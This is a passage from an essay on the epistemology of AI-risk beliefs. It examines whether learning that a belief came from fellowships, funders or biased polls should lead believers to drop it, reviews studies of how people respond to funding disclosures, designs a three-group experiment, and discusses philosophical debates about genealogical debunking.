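One commenter objected to these results because the organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook, recommended memos by prominent people who held it, and then polled the attendees. An organiser accepted the point about selection but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had already thought about the questions. Ruth gave up her figure when she learned something similar about the poll at her fellowship. Nobody has checked whether anyone who relied on the organisers' poll did the same.

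Even a survey with a proper baseline would be hard to interpret, because AI systems became much more capable over these two years and funding for AI safety grew several times over. Either change could have affected people's beliefs more than the attacks did.

### People who changed their minds

Survey averages can hide individuals who gave up the belief because they learned where it came from. But in published accounts, former believers often attribute their change of mind more to arguments about AI than to facts about the belief's origins.

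One author on the Effective Altruism Forum writes that they were convinced for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat. The author had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out and adopted the outlook of rationalists and effective altruists more or less by default. The work of the physicist David Deutsch then changed the author's mind. Deutsch holds that people can create explanations not contained in any past data. The author concludes that making language models larger will not give them this ability. The author also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without already having made it, and uses it against forecasts of AI progress.

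Sound or not, these arguments are about knowledge and machines, not about where the belief came from. The author also says that strict regulation would protect large AI companies from competition, but later added that this was not a comment on anyone's motives, having once sincerely held the same views. So the belief did come from the author's milieu, but learning this was not why the author gave it up. A belief picked up by default may be easier to argue away, in which case its origin would still have played some part.

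Alex Turner, an AI researcher, changed his mind about arguments he had helped develop. His doctoral work gave mathematical support to the idea that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. In his 2024 post "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", he rejected several standard arguments on technical grounds, including those that assume training a system with rewards makes it want reward, but he did not conclude that AI was safe.

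Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a criticism that has more to do with origins. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), she argued that people had incentives to claim that human-level AI was near, because such claims attract money and attention. If a believer relied on those people for her estimate, their incentives would be a reason to reconsider it. But she could stop believing that human-level AI is near and still hold (a), which gives no date.

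Torres is probably the best-known former longtermist, and now calls the work of Bostrom's institute and its offshoots "eugenics on steroids", in a Guardian interview that Drezner quotes. Torres objects to both longtermism's history and its content, including the danger that concern for trillions of future people could justify terrible harm to people alive now. The email cannot have made Torres leave, because they had been attacking longtermism in print since 2021. Torres still worried about AI after leaving, and in August 2022 published an opinion article in the Washington Post about how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. So one of the harshest critics of (c)'s origins seems to have kept believing something like (a).

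All these accounts depend on people's memories of their own thinking, which may be unreliable. Moss and colleagues matched some respondents to answers they had given a year earlier. On average, these people remembered their satisfaction shortly after FTX's collapse as 6.9, but had rated it 7.4 at the time. The researchers suggest that they may have been thinking of a low point some months later. If so, they confused two stages of a fairly recent event, and a former believer looking back over ten years could easily make a similar mistake about which discovery changed her mind.

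### People who stopped answering

If a believer learned where her belief came from, gave it up and left the community, she would have little reason to fill in its surveys. The surveys would then mostly count people who stayed, and this survivorship bias can make belief appear to have risen when it has fallen.

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and 600 of them hold (c). After a scandal, 100 of those 600 give up (c) and leave. Another 100 members who never held (c) also leave, disgusted with the leadership. The next survey reaches the remaining 800, of whom 500 hold (c). The share holding (c) has risen from 60% to 62.5%, even though one in six believers gave it up.

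Something like this could have happened after FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities found that people who favoured causes such as global poverty were more troubled by the crisis, and less willing to associate with effective altruism, than people who favoured longtermist causes. If more of the global poverty group left, the average rating for AI risk would have risen without anyone becoming more worried about it. The number of people rating causes fell by more than a third between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, but some of the missing people may not have seen the later survey. The surveys also overrepresent highly engaged members, who tend to rate AI risk higher than others.

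Leaving effective altruism doesn't show that someone stopped believing in AI risk. AI safety now has its own employers and funders, so a person can leave the community and still spend her career on AI risk.

To find out, someone would have to ask the people who left. Rethink Priorities could reach some of them by email, as it did for its 2023 follow-up, when it contacted earlier respondents who had agreed to hear about later surveys. Those who replied were more satisfied than people who found the survey elsewhere, so the most disillusioned may need payment or several reminders before they answer. A short questionnaire could cover which of the four claims they held when they last took part, which they hold now, and what changed their mind.

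## Designing an experiment that tells believers the origins

A questionnaire for people who left would still rely on their memories, and it couldn't separate the effect of the FTX scandal from the effect of ChatGPT. An experiment could avoid both problems. If a researcher randomly chooses which participants learn where a belief came from, both groups live through the same news about AI, and a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the disclosure.

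Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk believers. Field's survey comes closest in form, since he assigned texts at random and asked about beliefs before and after. But his texts were not about the readers' own beliefs, and he didn't contact the readers again. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports a follow-up with AI researchers who had discussed the arguments for AI risk with an interviewer. Of the 86 people the interviewer contacted, 82 replied. There was a tentative sign that the interviews had more lasting effects on people new to the subject. But everyone in that study had an interview, so it had no comparison group, and the interviews were about AI rather than the origins of anyone's beliefs.

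### Asking believers to predict themselves

It would be much easier to ask Ruth whether she would give up (c) if she learned that she got it from her fellowship. But to answer correctly, she would need to know how easily other people influence her, and people are bad judges of this.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, some participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have produced that rating, but they insisted that it was accurate and objective. This result makes Ruth's prediction especially hard to rely on, because the participants had just learned of a possible cause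 of their belief and decided that it didn't apply to them.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, suggests that people miss their own bias because they look for it by examining their thoughts, while bias mostly works outside awareness. They find nothing and conclude that they are unbiased. They also assume that they see things as they are, so anyone who disagrees with them seems biased.

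*Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (JBHE, 2015) describes a later study in which only one of 661 people claimed to be more biased than the average person. Unless the group was unusually fair-minded, many of the other 660 were wrong. One of the researchers said that most doctors who accept gifts from drug companies agree that a gift might unconsciously sway other doctors, but don't think it sways them. AI researchers may think the same way about grants.

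None of this shows that Ruth is biased about AI. If she says the fellowship had no effect on her, she may be right, but people who are wrong about this say the same thing. Her prediction could also be wrong in the other direction, since someone proud of following the evidence may sincerely promise to drop any belief with a bad origin and then keep such a belief after learning where it came from.

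### Doctors and economists who learned who paid

The best experiments on disclosure come from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors read about. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each trial had high, medium or low methodological quality. Each summary named no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. Each doctor read three of the 27 resulting versions.

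Doctors trusted the better trials more, as they should. But whatever a trial's quality, they thought less of it when a company had funded it. When the summary named a company rather than no funder, the odds ratio was 0.63 for rating the trial as highly rigorous, 0.71 for having confidence in its results, and 0.68 for being willing to prescribe the drug. An odds ratio of 0.68 means that if half the doctors would prescribe a drug when no funder was named, about 40% would when a company was named. The gap between company and NIH funding was wider. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* reports that doctors were only half as willing to prescribe the drugs in company trials as those in NIH trials.

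Some of the doctors may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post from NEJM, which published the study, the 269 participants knew it was about funding disclosure. But according to Science-Based Medicine, the invitations described a study of how doctors make prescribing decisions, so it is unclear how much the participants knew when they read the summaries.

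Two European trials that hid their purpose from participants found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real trials that drug companies had funded. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw only the funder's name, and a third saw both the funder's name and the authors' ties to the company. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Those who saw both were 0.4 points less confident on average than those who saw neither, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trial was only large enough to detect a big effect, and its results are compatible with a fall of as much as 1.3 points.

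*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar trial with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and a fictitious antipsychotic. On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the study's credibility 4.64 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that chance could again explain. Yet the same psychiatrists later agreed, at an average of 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. Those who most distrusted company funding judged the company-funded summary no more harshly than the others did. People can therefore hold a standard and fail to apply it to a particular case, so knowing Ruth's standards does not tell us what she would do with a disclosure.

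The largest recent study found a bigger effect, but measured it differently. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Respondents read a study's main finding, said how much they believed it, learned of a conflict of interest, and then said how much this had changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. That figure depends partly on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat" lower trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" lower trust as a 50% fall.

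Barrios and colleagues told everyone what the survey was about and asked them how far they had changed their minds, which is close to asking Ruth to predict her own reaction. These choices may explain why the effect was so much larger than in the French and Dutch trials, although the respondents and topics also differed.

Some of the economists also seemed more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When the author of a study on a trading strategy had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation but by only 15% among finance specialists. When the author of an antitrust paper had been a paid expert witness, the industrial organisation specialists were more forgiving than the finance specialists. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers acknowledge bias in other people but not in close colleagues. If AI safety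 researchers are similar, they may underrate the influence of their own funders, while academics in rival fields may overrate it.

The size of the payment mattered less than one might expect. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. A critic who tells believers that donors have spent over a billion dollars on AI safety may therefore have little more effect than one who says that donors paid for a particular programme.

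### Three groups

In all these studies, people judged a stranger's research. Someone who learns an unflattering fact about her own teachers or employer may also react emotionally, and that reaction can spread to unrelated matters. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted American scientists in general less, although most of those scientists had no part in it. Biden supporters' trust did not change significantly.

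An experiment that compared believers who learned the origin with believers who learned nothing would mix this kind of reaction with the one Geuss's test is about. It needs another group that hears equally bad news that has nothing to do with how they came to their belief. Suppose a researcher recruits people who attended fellowships like Ruth's, in order to test (c), and divides them by lot into three groups:

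- **The origin group** learns how the fellowship influenced people's belief in (c). The organisers left critical papers off the reading list, and fellows who came to favour (c) over the summer had mostly read nothing else on the subject.
- **The bad-news group** learns a true fact that is just as unflattering but played no part in the belief. For example, two years after these fellows left, the organisers spent a travel fund for students on a director's rent.
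- **The neutral group** learns something of no importance, such as how the organisers schedule their interviews.

All three texts should have the same length and tone. Before the experiment, outsiders who don't know its purpose should rate how embarrassing several facts would be, so that the researcher can choose two with similar ratings. She also needs to check that the fact for the bad-news group is irrelevant to how the fellows acquired their belief. A misused travel fund, for example, can't be the origin of the belief if the fellows' application forms show that they held it before the misuse.

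The travel fund may not be quite irrelevant. If the organisers were dishonest about money, fellows might wonder whether they were also dishonest about the reading list. The bad-news group would then give up (c) partly for a good reason, and comparing it with the origin group would make the origin look less important than it is. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing bad news about someone who had nothing to do with teaching, but she probably can't remove it. If she finds only a small difference between the two groups, she should treat it as a cautious estimate of the origin's effect.

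The researcher should question everyone before the disclosure and again afterwards, at the intervals used for a single believer, up to six months. Each time, people would say whether they accept each of the claims (a) to (d), with a stated figure and date for (b), and how confident they are from 0 to 100. They would also give their main reason in their own words. Somebody who doesn't know which group each person belongs to should sort these reasons, using the scheme for individual verdicts. As in that scheme, the researcher also needs to know whether people understood and accepted what they were told.

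Asking about all four claims also helps show why belief falls. The reading list was about priorities, so it should mainly affect (c). If belief in (a) falls just as far, the fellows have probably lost trust in the whole field rather than found that they had no reason left to believe (c).

Everything the researcher tells people must be true, and she should tell everyone all the facts once the experiment is over. Until then, she has to keep the groups from telling each other what they learned. Former fellows share houses and offices, so a person in the neutral group could hear about the reading list. She could assign everyone in a cohort to the same group, though she would then need more people.

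### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produced the following results. The figures are invented.

| Group | Hold (c) before | Hold (c) after six months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Bad news | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Neutral | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

Belief fell by 3 points even in the neutral group. Perhaps the news about AI was reassuring that spring, or the questions made people reconsider. Subtracting these 3 points leaves a fall of 9 points in the origin group. If the researcher had left out the bad-news group, she would have reported that learning the origin reduced belief by 9 points.

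The origin group fell 9 points, but the bad-news group fell 7 without learning anything about the origin. So about 7 of the 9 points look like a reaction to bad news. If the bad-news group had ended at 56%, the origin would have accounted for 8 of the 9 points, and the critic would have had much better evidence.

These percentages also show only net change. A 2-point difference could mean that 2% of the group gave up (c) because of its origin, or that 5% gave it up and 3% adopted it after reading the papers the organisers had left out. The researcher can tell these apart only by looking at individual answers and reasons. Even if the whole 12-point drop in the origin group came from people whose belief failed the test, and nobody newly adopted (c), four-fifths of those who held it at the start would still hold it.

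### How far beliefs about AI move

Before deciding how many people to recruit, the researcher has to guess how large the effect will be. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, suggest that beliefs about AI risk can be very hard to change.

From June to October 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. They worked alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuading one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were barely closer.

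In 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical. Neither group changed its view much. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Koçak and colleagues note that months of adversarial collaboration between experts on AI risk produced little convergence.

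The participants' answers depended heavily on the question. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. An experiment on believers should therefore specify the exact outcome and period that (a) and (b) refer to, or people may seem to change their minds when they have only read the question differently.

The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and AI has since progressed faster than either group expected. The median expert thought an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same people might give very different estimates today, but the projects are still useful evidence of how little people changed their minds when others argued with them.

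The superforecasters moved as little as the experts did, and both sides may have heard most of the arguments before. So the experts' lack of response to arguments doesn't necessarily mean that arguments never supported their belief, as a critic might conclude. Telling people where their belief came from might have more effect, since that would be new to them.

More recent studies on other subjects have shifted beliefs considerably. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their reasons with a language model that answered with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes another study, in which such conversations worked equally well whether or not people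 thought they were talking to a machine.

These conversations provided evidence about whether the theories were true, not about why people believed them, so they are not examples of Geuss's test. AI researchers, unlike conspiracy theorists, have also usually met the main objections to their view. But the language model responded to each person's own reasons, and a disclosure could also be tailored to each person. Ruth is more likely to reconsider (c) if she sees her own reading list and application form than if she reads about donors in general.

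### How many believers it would take

In the medical study by Kesselheim and colleagues, naming a company had about the same effect as a fall from 50% to 40%. Suppose the researcher wants to be able to detect a fall of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who hold the belief in two groups, the number of people she needs in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

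The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real effect, she would wrongly report one in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so she has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With shares of 50% and 40%, the formula gives about 385 people per group, or 1,155 in all. If the share falls only to 45%, she needs about 1,560 per group, or 4,680 in all, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

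The AI safety field may not have enough people for this experiment. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Detecting a 10-point fall would have required all of them, and detecting a 5-point fall would have required more than four times as many. The field is probably larger now because funding has recently increased.

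Many of them would also decline to take part. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. At that rate, the researcher would have to invite 11,550 people to get 1,155. But Kesselheim and colleagues got a 53% response rate after offering $50 and sending several reminders, and the interviewer who followed up AI researchers by email heard from 95% of them. Some participants would also drop out. If 30% did so before the six-month questionnaire, the researcher would need to start with 1,650 to finish with 1,155.

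Some design choices would push the number up further:

- If she compares all three pairs of groups, she has three chances of finding a difference by luck. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the significance level for each comparison to 1.67%. The same correction here would raise 385 to about 513 per group. She can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, which should be between the origin and bad-news groups.
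- If she assigns whole cohorts to a group, members of the same cohort will tend to answer alike, so each person adds less information. With cohorts of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, she would need almost twice as many people, or about 750 per group.

But she already knows how confident each person was before the disclosure, and adjusting for this removes much of the variation between people. If confidence before and after has a correlation of 0.8, she needs only 36% as many people to detect the same change in average confidence. For an effect comparable to the 10-point fall, that is about 140 people per group, or 420 in all. She might be able to recruit that many within the AI safety field, though they would be a large share of the people who work there.

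With 385 people per group, the 2-point difference in the invented result would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Learning the origin might have reduced belief by anywhere from 5 points less to 9 points more than the bad news did, so the researcher couldn't conclude that the origin made no difference. To detect a 2-point difference reliably, she would need about 9,800 people per group, more than any experiment on AI safety researchers could include.

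A strong claim is much easier to test. Suppose a critic says that most believers in (c) could not keep it if they knew where it came from. If 60% held (c) to begin with, fewer than 30% of the origin group should still hold it at the end. If the bad-news group ended at 50%, the researcher would need only about 90 people per group to detect the difference. A study of a few hundred former fellows could therefore show whether the strongest version of the charge is wrong, but not whether learning the origin has a small effect.

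The researcher could find more participants outside the field. The 2024 survey of effective altruists, for instance, reached more than a thousand people who gave AI risk a high priority. A polling company could also supply as many members of the public as she could afford, which is how Barrios and colleagues got their 1,500. But it is hard to say where members of the public got their views of AI, so the researcher might not know what to tell them. If they gave up (a) after a disclosure, this wouldn't show that researchers who know the arguments would do the same. The experiment could also include sceptics, who would learn about the origins of their own view.

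### Who should run it

People will judge the experiment partly by who paid for it and who designed it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts of framing its survey questions to suit effective altruism, because the group had received money from the movement's funders. Believers would have the same suspicion about an experiment designed by a known critic. Expertise may matter too. In three small experiments reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), readers trusted a scientist more when the person who disagreed with her lacked relevant expertise. AI researchers might likewise dismiss a disclosure from someone who seems not to understand their field.

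A believer and a critic should therefore design the experiment together, funded by someone with no stake in AI safety or AI companies. Before recruiting anyone, they would have to agree on the wording of the three texts, the main comparison, and how far belief would have to fall to support the critic's view. They would probably argue longest over the text for the origin group, because nobody has yet shown how much any fellowship or grant influenced what people believe.

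## Whether the origin of a belief is a reason to give it up

Suppose the believer and the critic run their experiment, and half of the former fellows who held (c) give it up after learning how the organisers chose the reading list. The experiment would show how these people respond to learning where their belief came from, but not whether they are right to respond that way.

In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) separates these two questions. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols had predicted that colleagues who learned how much philosophical judgements vary between cultures would have a crisis like that of a Christian child who learns about other religions and realises that he would have grown up a Hindu in another household. Srinivasan thinks the prediction may well be right, and that anyone who has taught first-year philosophy students will have seen something similar.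 But she writes, "Not every crisis is rational." She believes that Paris is the capital of France because somebody taught her that, and being reminded of this gives her no reason to doubt it.

People can also be wrong to give up a belief, or to keep it, after learning where it came from. A mother might stop trusting a vaccine when she learns that the manufacturer printed the leaflet, even though the leaflet cites sound trials that she could look up. A gambler might keep using a roulette system after learning that it came from the casino's gift shop. Geuss's test requires believers to find that they have no reason left for their belief, and they can be mistaken about that too.

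### Oxford or Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a strongly political upbringing. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he compares it to a religious upbringing, because both produce intense belief in things most other people think are obviously false. But his most troubling example is about a technical question in philosophy.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a real distinction between analytic sentences, which are true just because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Cohen did his graduate work at Oxford, though he could have gone to Harvard, where Quine rejected the distinction. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen accepted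 it, and realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

Some of this pattern may come from selection, because a student who admired Quine had a reason to choose Harvard. But suppose Cohen was right that he would have held the opposite view if he had studied there. Nobody had bribed him or hidden Quine's papers from him. Both groups were clever, knew the same arguments, and could defend their view at length. So he could not reassure himself by checking that he had reasons, because he would also have had reasons for the opposite view at Harvard, and having studied at Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is real.

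Cohen kept his belief after learning where it came from, so it passes Geuss's test, but the discovery still disturbed him. An AI researcher could have the same experience. Depending on which laboratory she joins, her supervisor and friends may worry about losing control of AI or think that worry is a distraction. She reads much the same papers in either place, and after five years she can argue for whichever view she holds.

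### Why origin alone may not be enough

When someone says "you just believe that because...", the cause they name may also be a good reason. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy. In explaining how he came to believe it, he may also give his grounds for it. White asks what else would have to be true for the cause to count against the belief. He allows that learning the cause can draw attention to something relevant, such as the fact that equally capable people disagree, but he denies that the cause counts against the belief on its own. On this view, Cohen's real problem is that excellent philosophers at Harvard think he is wrong, which he could have learned at a conference without thinking about his own education.

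To show that origin matters in itself, a critic needs a general rule about which origins are bad. One possible rule is that a belief is unjustified if we can fully explain why someone holds it without mentioning the fact believed. This rule gives the right answer about a man who thinks a horse will win because he dreamed it. But *Epistemology of debunking II* (2026), a handout for a university course, describes White's objection that the rule fails for beliefs about the future. Tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause anyone to expect it today. Under this rule, every forecast would therefore be unjustified, including (a) and the forecast that AI will be safe.

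The handout doesn't find this objection decisive, because a belief about the future may be a special case of a belief in a general truth, and general truths can help explain what we believe. The Earth's rotation explains the sunrises we have seen and will also cause the next one. A future AI catastrophe cannot have caused Ruth's belief in (a), so it is better to ask whether the two could share a cause. The way AI systems learn can cause both her belief and, if it happens, the catastrophe. She observed something about how such systems learn when her game-playing program exploited a fault in the scoring. The poll at her fellowship gave her no comparable link to the facts behind (b), or none that she knew about.

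Another possible rule is that a belief should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. A critic could say that if AI were perfectly safe, donors would still have paid for the same fellowships and Ruth would believe the same things. Srinivasan replies that this rule excludes far too many beliefs. A brain in a vat would still believe that it was not one, so by this rule nobody knows that they are not a brain in a vat, and it seems to follow that nobody knows that they have hands.

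Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, thinks that the critic's best hope is a rule about safety in the epistemological sense. A way of forming beliefs is unsafe if it could easily have led to false ones. But people will disagree about how someone formed a belief. Suppose an opponent tells Srinivasan that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education, which could easily have given her false beliefs. She would answer that her feminism rests on reflection about women's experiences, not simply on what she was taught. Her opponent would reply that she can call this a better method only by assuming that feminism is true. Srinivasan thinks that nobody can settle such a dispute without relying on the disputed beliefs.

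She adds that the critic's safety rule may also give him a reason to doubt the rule itself. People are much more likely to accept it if they studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years, so a critic who distrusts beliefs that depend on someone's education should distrust his own rule. Cohen's discovery would then apply to the principles people use to judge it.

The problem of identifying the method seems less serious for some beliefs about AI than for feminism. Ruth might say she got (b) by examining how AI systems behave, while the critic says she got it by trusting people at the fellowship. Her dated messages are evidence about who is right, and reading them doesn't require an opinion about whether AI is dangerous. They could also test both methods on questions that events have since answered, such as what AI systems would be able to do by 2025. They couldn't do this for (c), because no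 event will show that preventing extinction should come before preventing discrimination. So Srinivasan's objection protects (c) better than (b).

Srinivasan doesn't conclude that we can ignore origins. A sceptical argument that defeats itself may still have a true conclusion. And someone who keeps a belief after learning that other people's circumstances led them to the opposite one has to suppose that she was lucky in hers, which Srinivasan calls "genealogical luck". Ruth would have to suppose that her fellowship happened to lead her to the truth while equally bright students elsewhere missed it. That can happen, but those students could say the same about themselves, so she needs some further reason to think she was the lucky one.

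### Leiter's case for suspicion

Brian Leiter, who writes about Marx and Nietzsche, disagrees with both White and Srinivasan in *On the Relevance of Etiology to Justification* (2023). In a summary on his blog, Leiter Reports, he says they hold that the origin of a belief can only bring other relevant facts to our attention. He argues that the origin bears directly on whether a person is justified in holding the belief.

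The dispute about Malthus was about whether the good reasons for his belief were *his* reasons. The same question arises for a juror who has heard conclusive evidence against a man but thinks he is guilty because of the tattoos on his face. Her belief is true and the evidence supports it, but she isn't justified in holding it because she doesn't base it on that evidence. Her mistake is in what produced her belief, which is what a critic of origins wants to examine.

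In an earlier post on Leiter Reports (2004), Leiter drew on Edmund Gettier, who convinced most philosophers in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. A standard example is a man who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. If the way a belief came about can stop it from being knowledge, then Marx, Nietzsche and Freud were not making a simple logical mistake when they treated the causes of beliefs as grounds for suspicion.

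Leiter seems right about the juror. But once she notices what influenced her, she can go back to the evidence and hold the same belief for a better reason. White could accept that too, so he and Leiter may disagree mainly about whether her belief was justified before she noticed. The same goes for Ruth's figure of 20%. If the origin of a belief counts directly, she may have been unjustified from the moment she took the figure from a badly chosen poll. If it counts only once she learns of it, the figure may have been reasonable until somebody told her how the organisers chose the participants. On either view, the poll no longer justifies her figure after that.

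DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, describe a narrower way for origins to matter. They argue that telling a person where her belief came from prompts her to check whether someone indoctrinated her, and that this check matters in itself. Ruth's reading list was one-sided, which is a bad sign. But she found the missing papers easily and nobody discouraged her from reading them, so "indoctrination" is probably too strong a word.

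Nietzsche seems to have been more careful about origins than his reputation suggests. *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking* (Queloz and Cueni 2019) collects passages in which he denies that finding the origin of a value is the same as criticising it. He wrote that even if a morality had grown out of an error, this would not affect its worth. But in a note from 1884 he made an exception for values whose force depends on what people *believe* about their origin. Such a value loses its force if people find out that they were wrong about where it came from.

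Many believers in AI risk may fall under this exception. Someone who says "I worked this out for myself" or "all these experts came to the same conclusion separately" is giving the belief's supposed origin as a reason to trust it. If she is wrong about the origin, she has lost that reason, whether or not the origin of a belief is generally a reason to give it up.

### Beliefs that justify the people who spread them

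In *Ideology Critique without Morality* (2023), Uğur Aytac and Enzo Rossi limit the question of when a belief's origin matters to legitimating beliefs, which are beliefs that justify someone's power. They think a society that lets the powerful decide whether they should have power is as reckless as a journal editor who lets an author referee her own manuscript, even if nobody understands the subject better than she does.

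They explain the process with two imaginary groups. Group A has power over group B, and its members believe that it should. People tend to interpret evidence to fit their own group's position, which psychologists call politically motivated reasoning, so A's belief in its own legitimacy is probably due in part to A's interests. Group B may reason just as badly, but A can spread its view further and protect it from challenge. Eventually B accepts A's view, which helps keep A in power.

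A belief fails Aytac and Rossi's test if hierarchical power explains why so many people hold it and the belief's survival helps preserve the social order that depends on that power. They say such a belief is unwarranted whether or not it is true. They also deny that this commits the genetic fallacy. A man might support absolute monarchy because adults drilled it into him as a child, or because he read Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found it convincing. Their criticism applies to his belief if he was indoctrinated, but it doesn't refute Hobbes's argument, which still has to be answered on its merits.

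Like Williams, they don't want to condemn everything that people learn from authorities. A maths teacher may have a self-serving belief in her own authority, but Pythagoras's theorem isn't about her authority, and a good pupil eventually sees the proof for himself. Like Williams's test, theirs therefore suits (d) better than (a), because the AI companies' position depends partly on people accepting (d).

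It is less clear that (d) meets the other condition. AI companies have money and easy access to politicians, but they don't control what the public hears about (d). Many believers in (a) reject (d), and so do many people who think the companies should worry about present harms instead. A critic might do better to apply the test inside a single company, where the people who benefit most from (d) also decide whom to hire and promote. Even there, the critic would have to show that their power explains why the staff accept (d).

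Sleat (2025), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, argues that Aytac and Rossi move too quickly from suspecting a belief to concluding that it lacks warrant. A powerful group always has an interest in beliefs that support its position, but an interest doesn't automatically distort anyone's reasoning. If it did, we would have to reject every justification of a hierarchy because it justifies a hierarchy. Sleat also thinks that motivated reasoning explains only false beliefs. When we say that a father deceives himself about his son's drug use, we imply that the son is using drugs. So a critic who accuses a company's founders of motivated reasoning about (d) would also have to show that (d) is false.

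Rossi replied two months later, drawing on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. An unreliable process can still sometimes produce a true belief, which seems to answer Sleat's point about falsehood. For example, a father who would have believed in his son's innocence whatever the evidence may turn out to be right, but he was still not reasoning well.

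It doesn't fully answer the point about suspicion. Showing that a process *might* be biased isn't enough to show that it is unreliable. Rossi says the danger goes beyond a belief suiting the powerful, because research shows that motivated reasoning tends to produce false beliefs. But the critic still has to show that such reasoning produced this particular belief, and how strongly it did so. For (d), he could start by testing the assumption that a careful company would stay careful while racing. He could collect companies' safety promises and check how many they kept once a competitor moved ahead. If the founders had been much too optimistic, that would be good evidence that their way of thinking about (d) was unreliable.

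Rossi also answers Rebecca Clark, who worries that his approach would make people give up beliefs for which they have other good reasons. He says it is easy to imagine someone with ninety-nine good reasons and one bad one, but he doubts that widely held beliefs about the legitimacy of a social order usually have that kind of support. He may be right about patriarchy, one of his main examples, but nobody seems to have checked how many people who believe (d) have a reason that did not come from someone who profits from the belief.

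### Ten experts or two

Most people cannot examine the whole case for AI risk and have to rely partly on experts. When they rely on experts, the effect of a shared milieu can be calculated.

Suppose a civil servant thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Ten experts then tell her that it will. She thinks an expert is twice as likely to say this if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, she should double the odds of a catastrophe for each expert.

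A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so they become 1,024 to 99. As a probability, this is 1,024 / (1,024 + 99), or about 91%.

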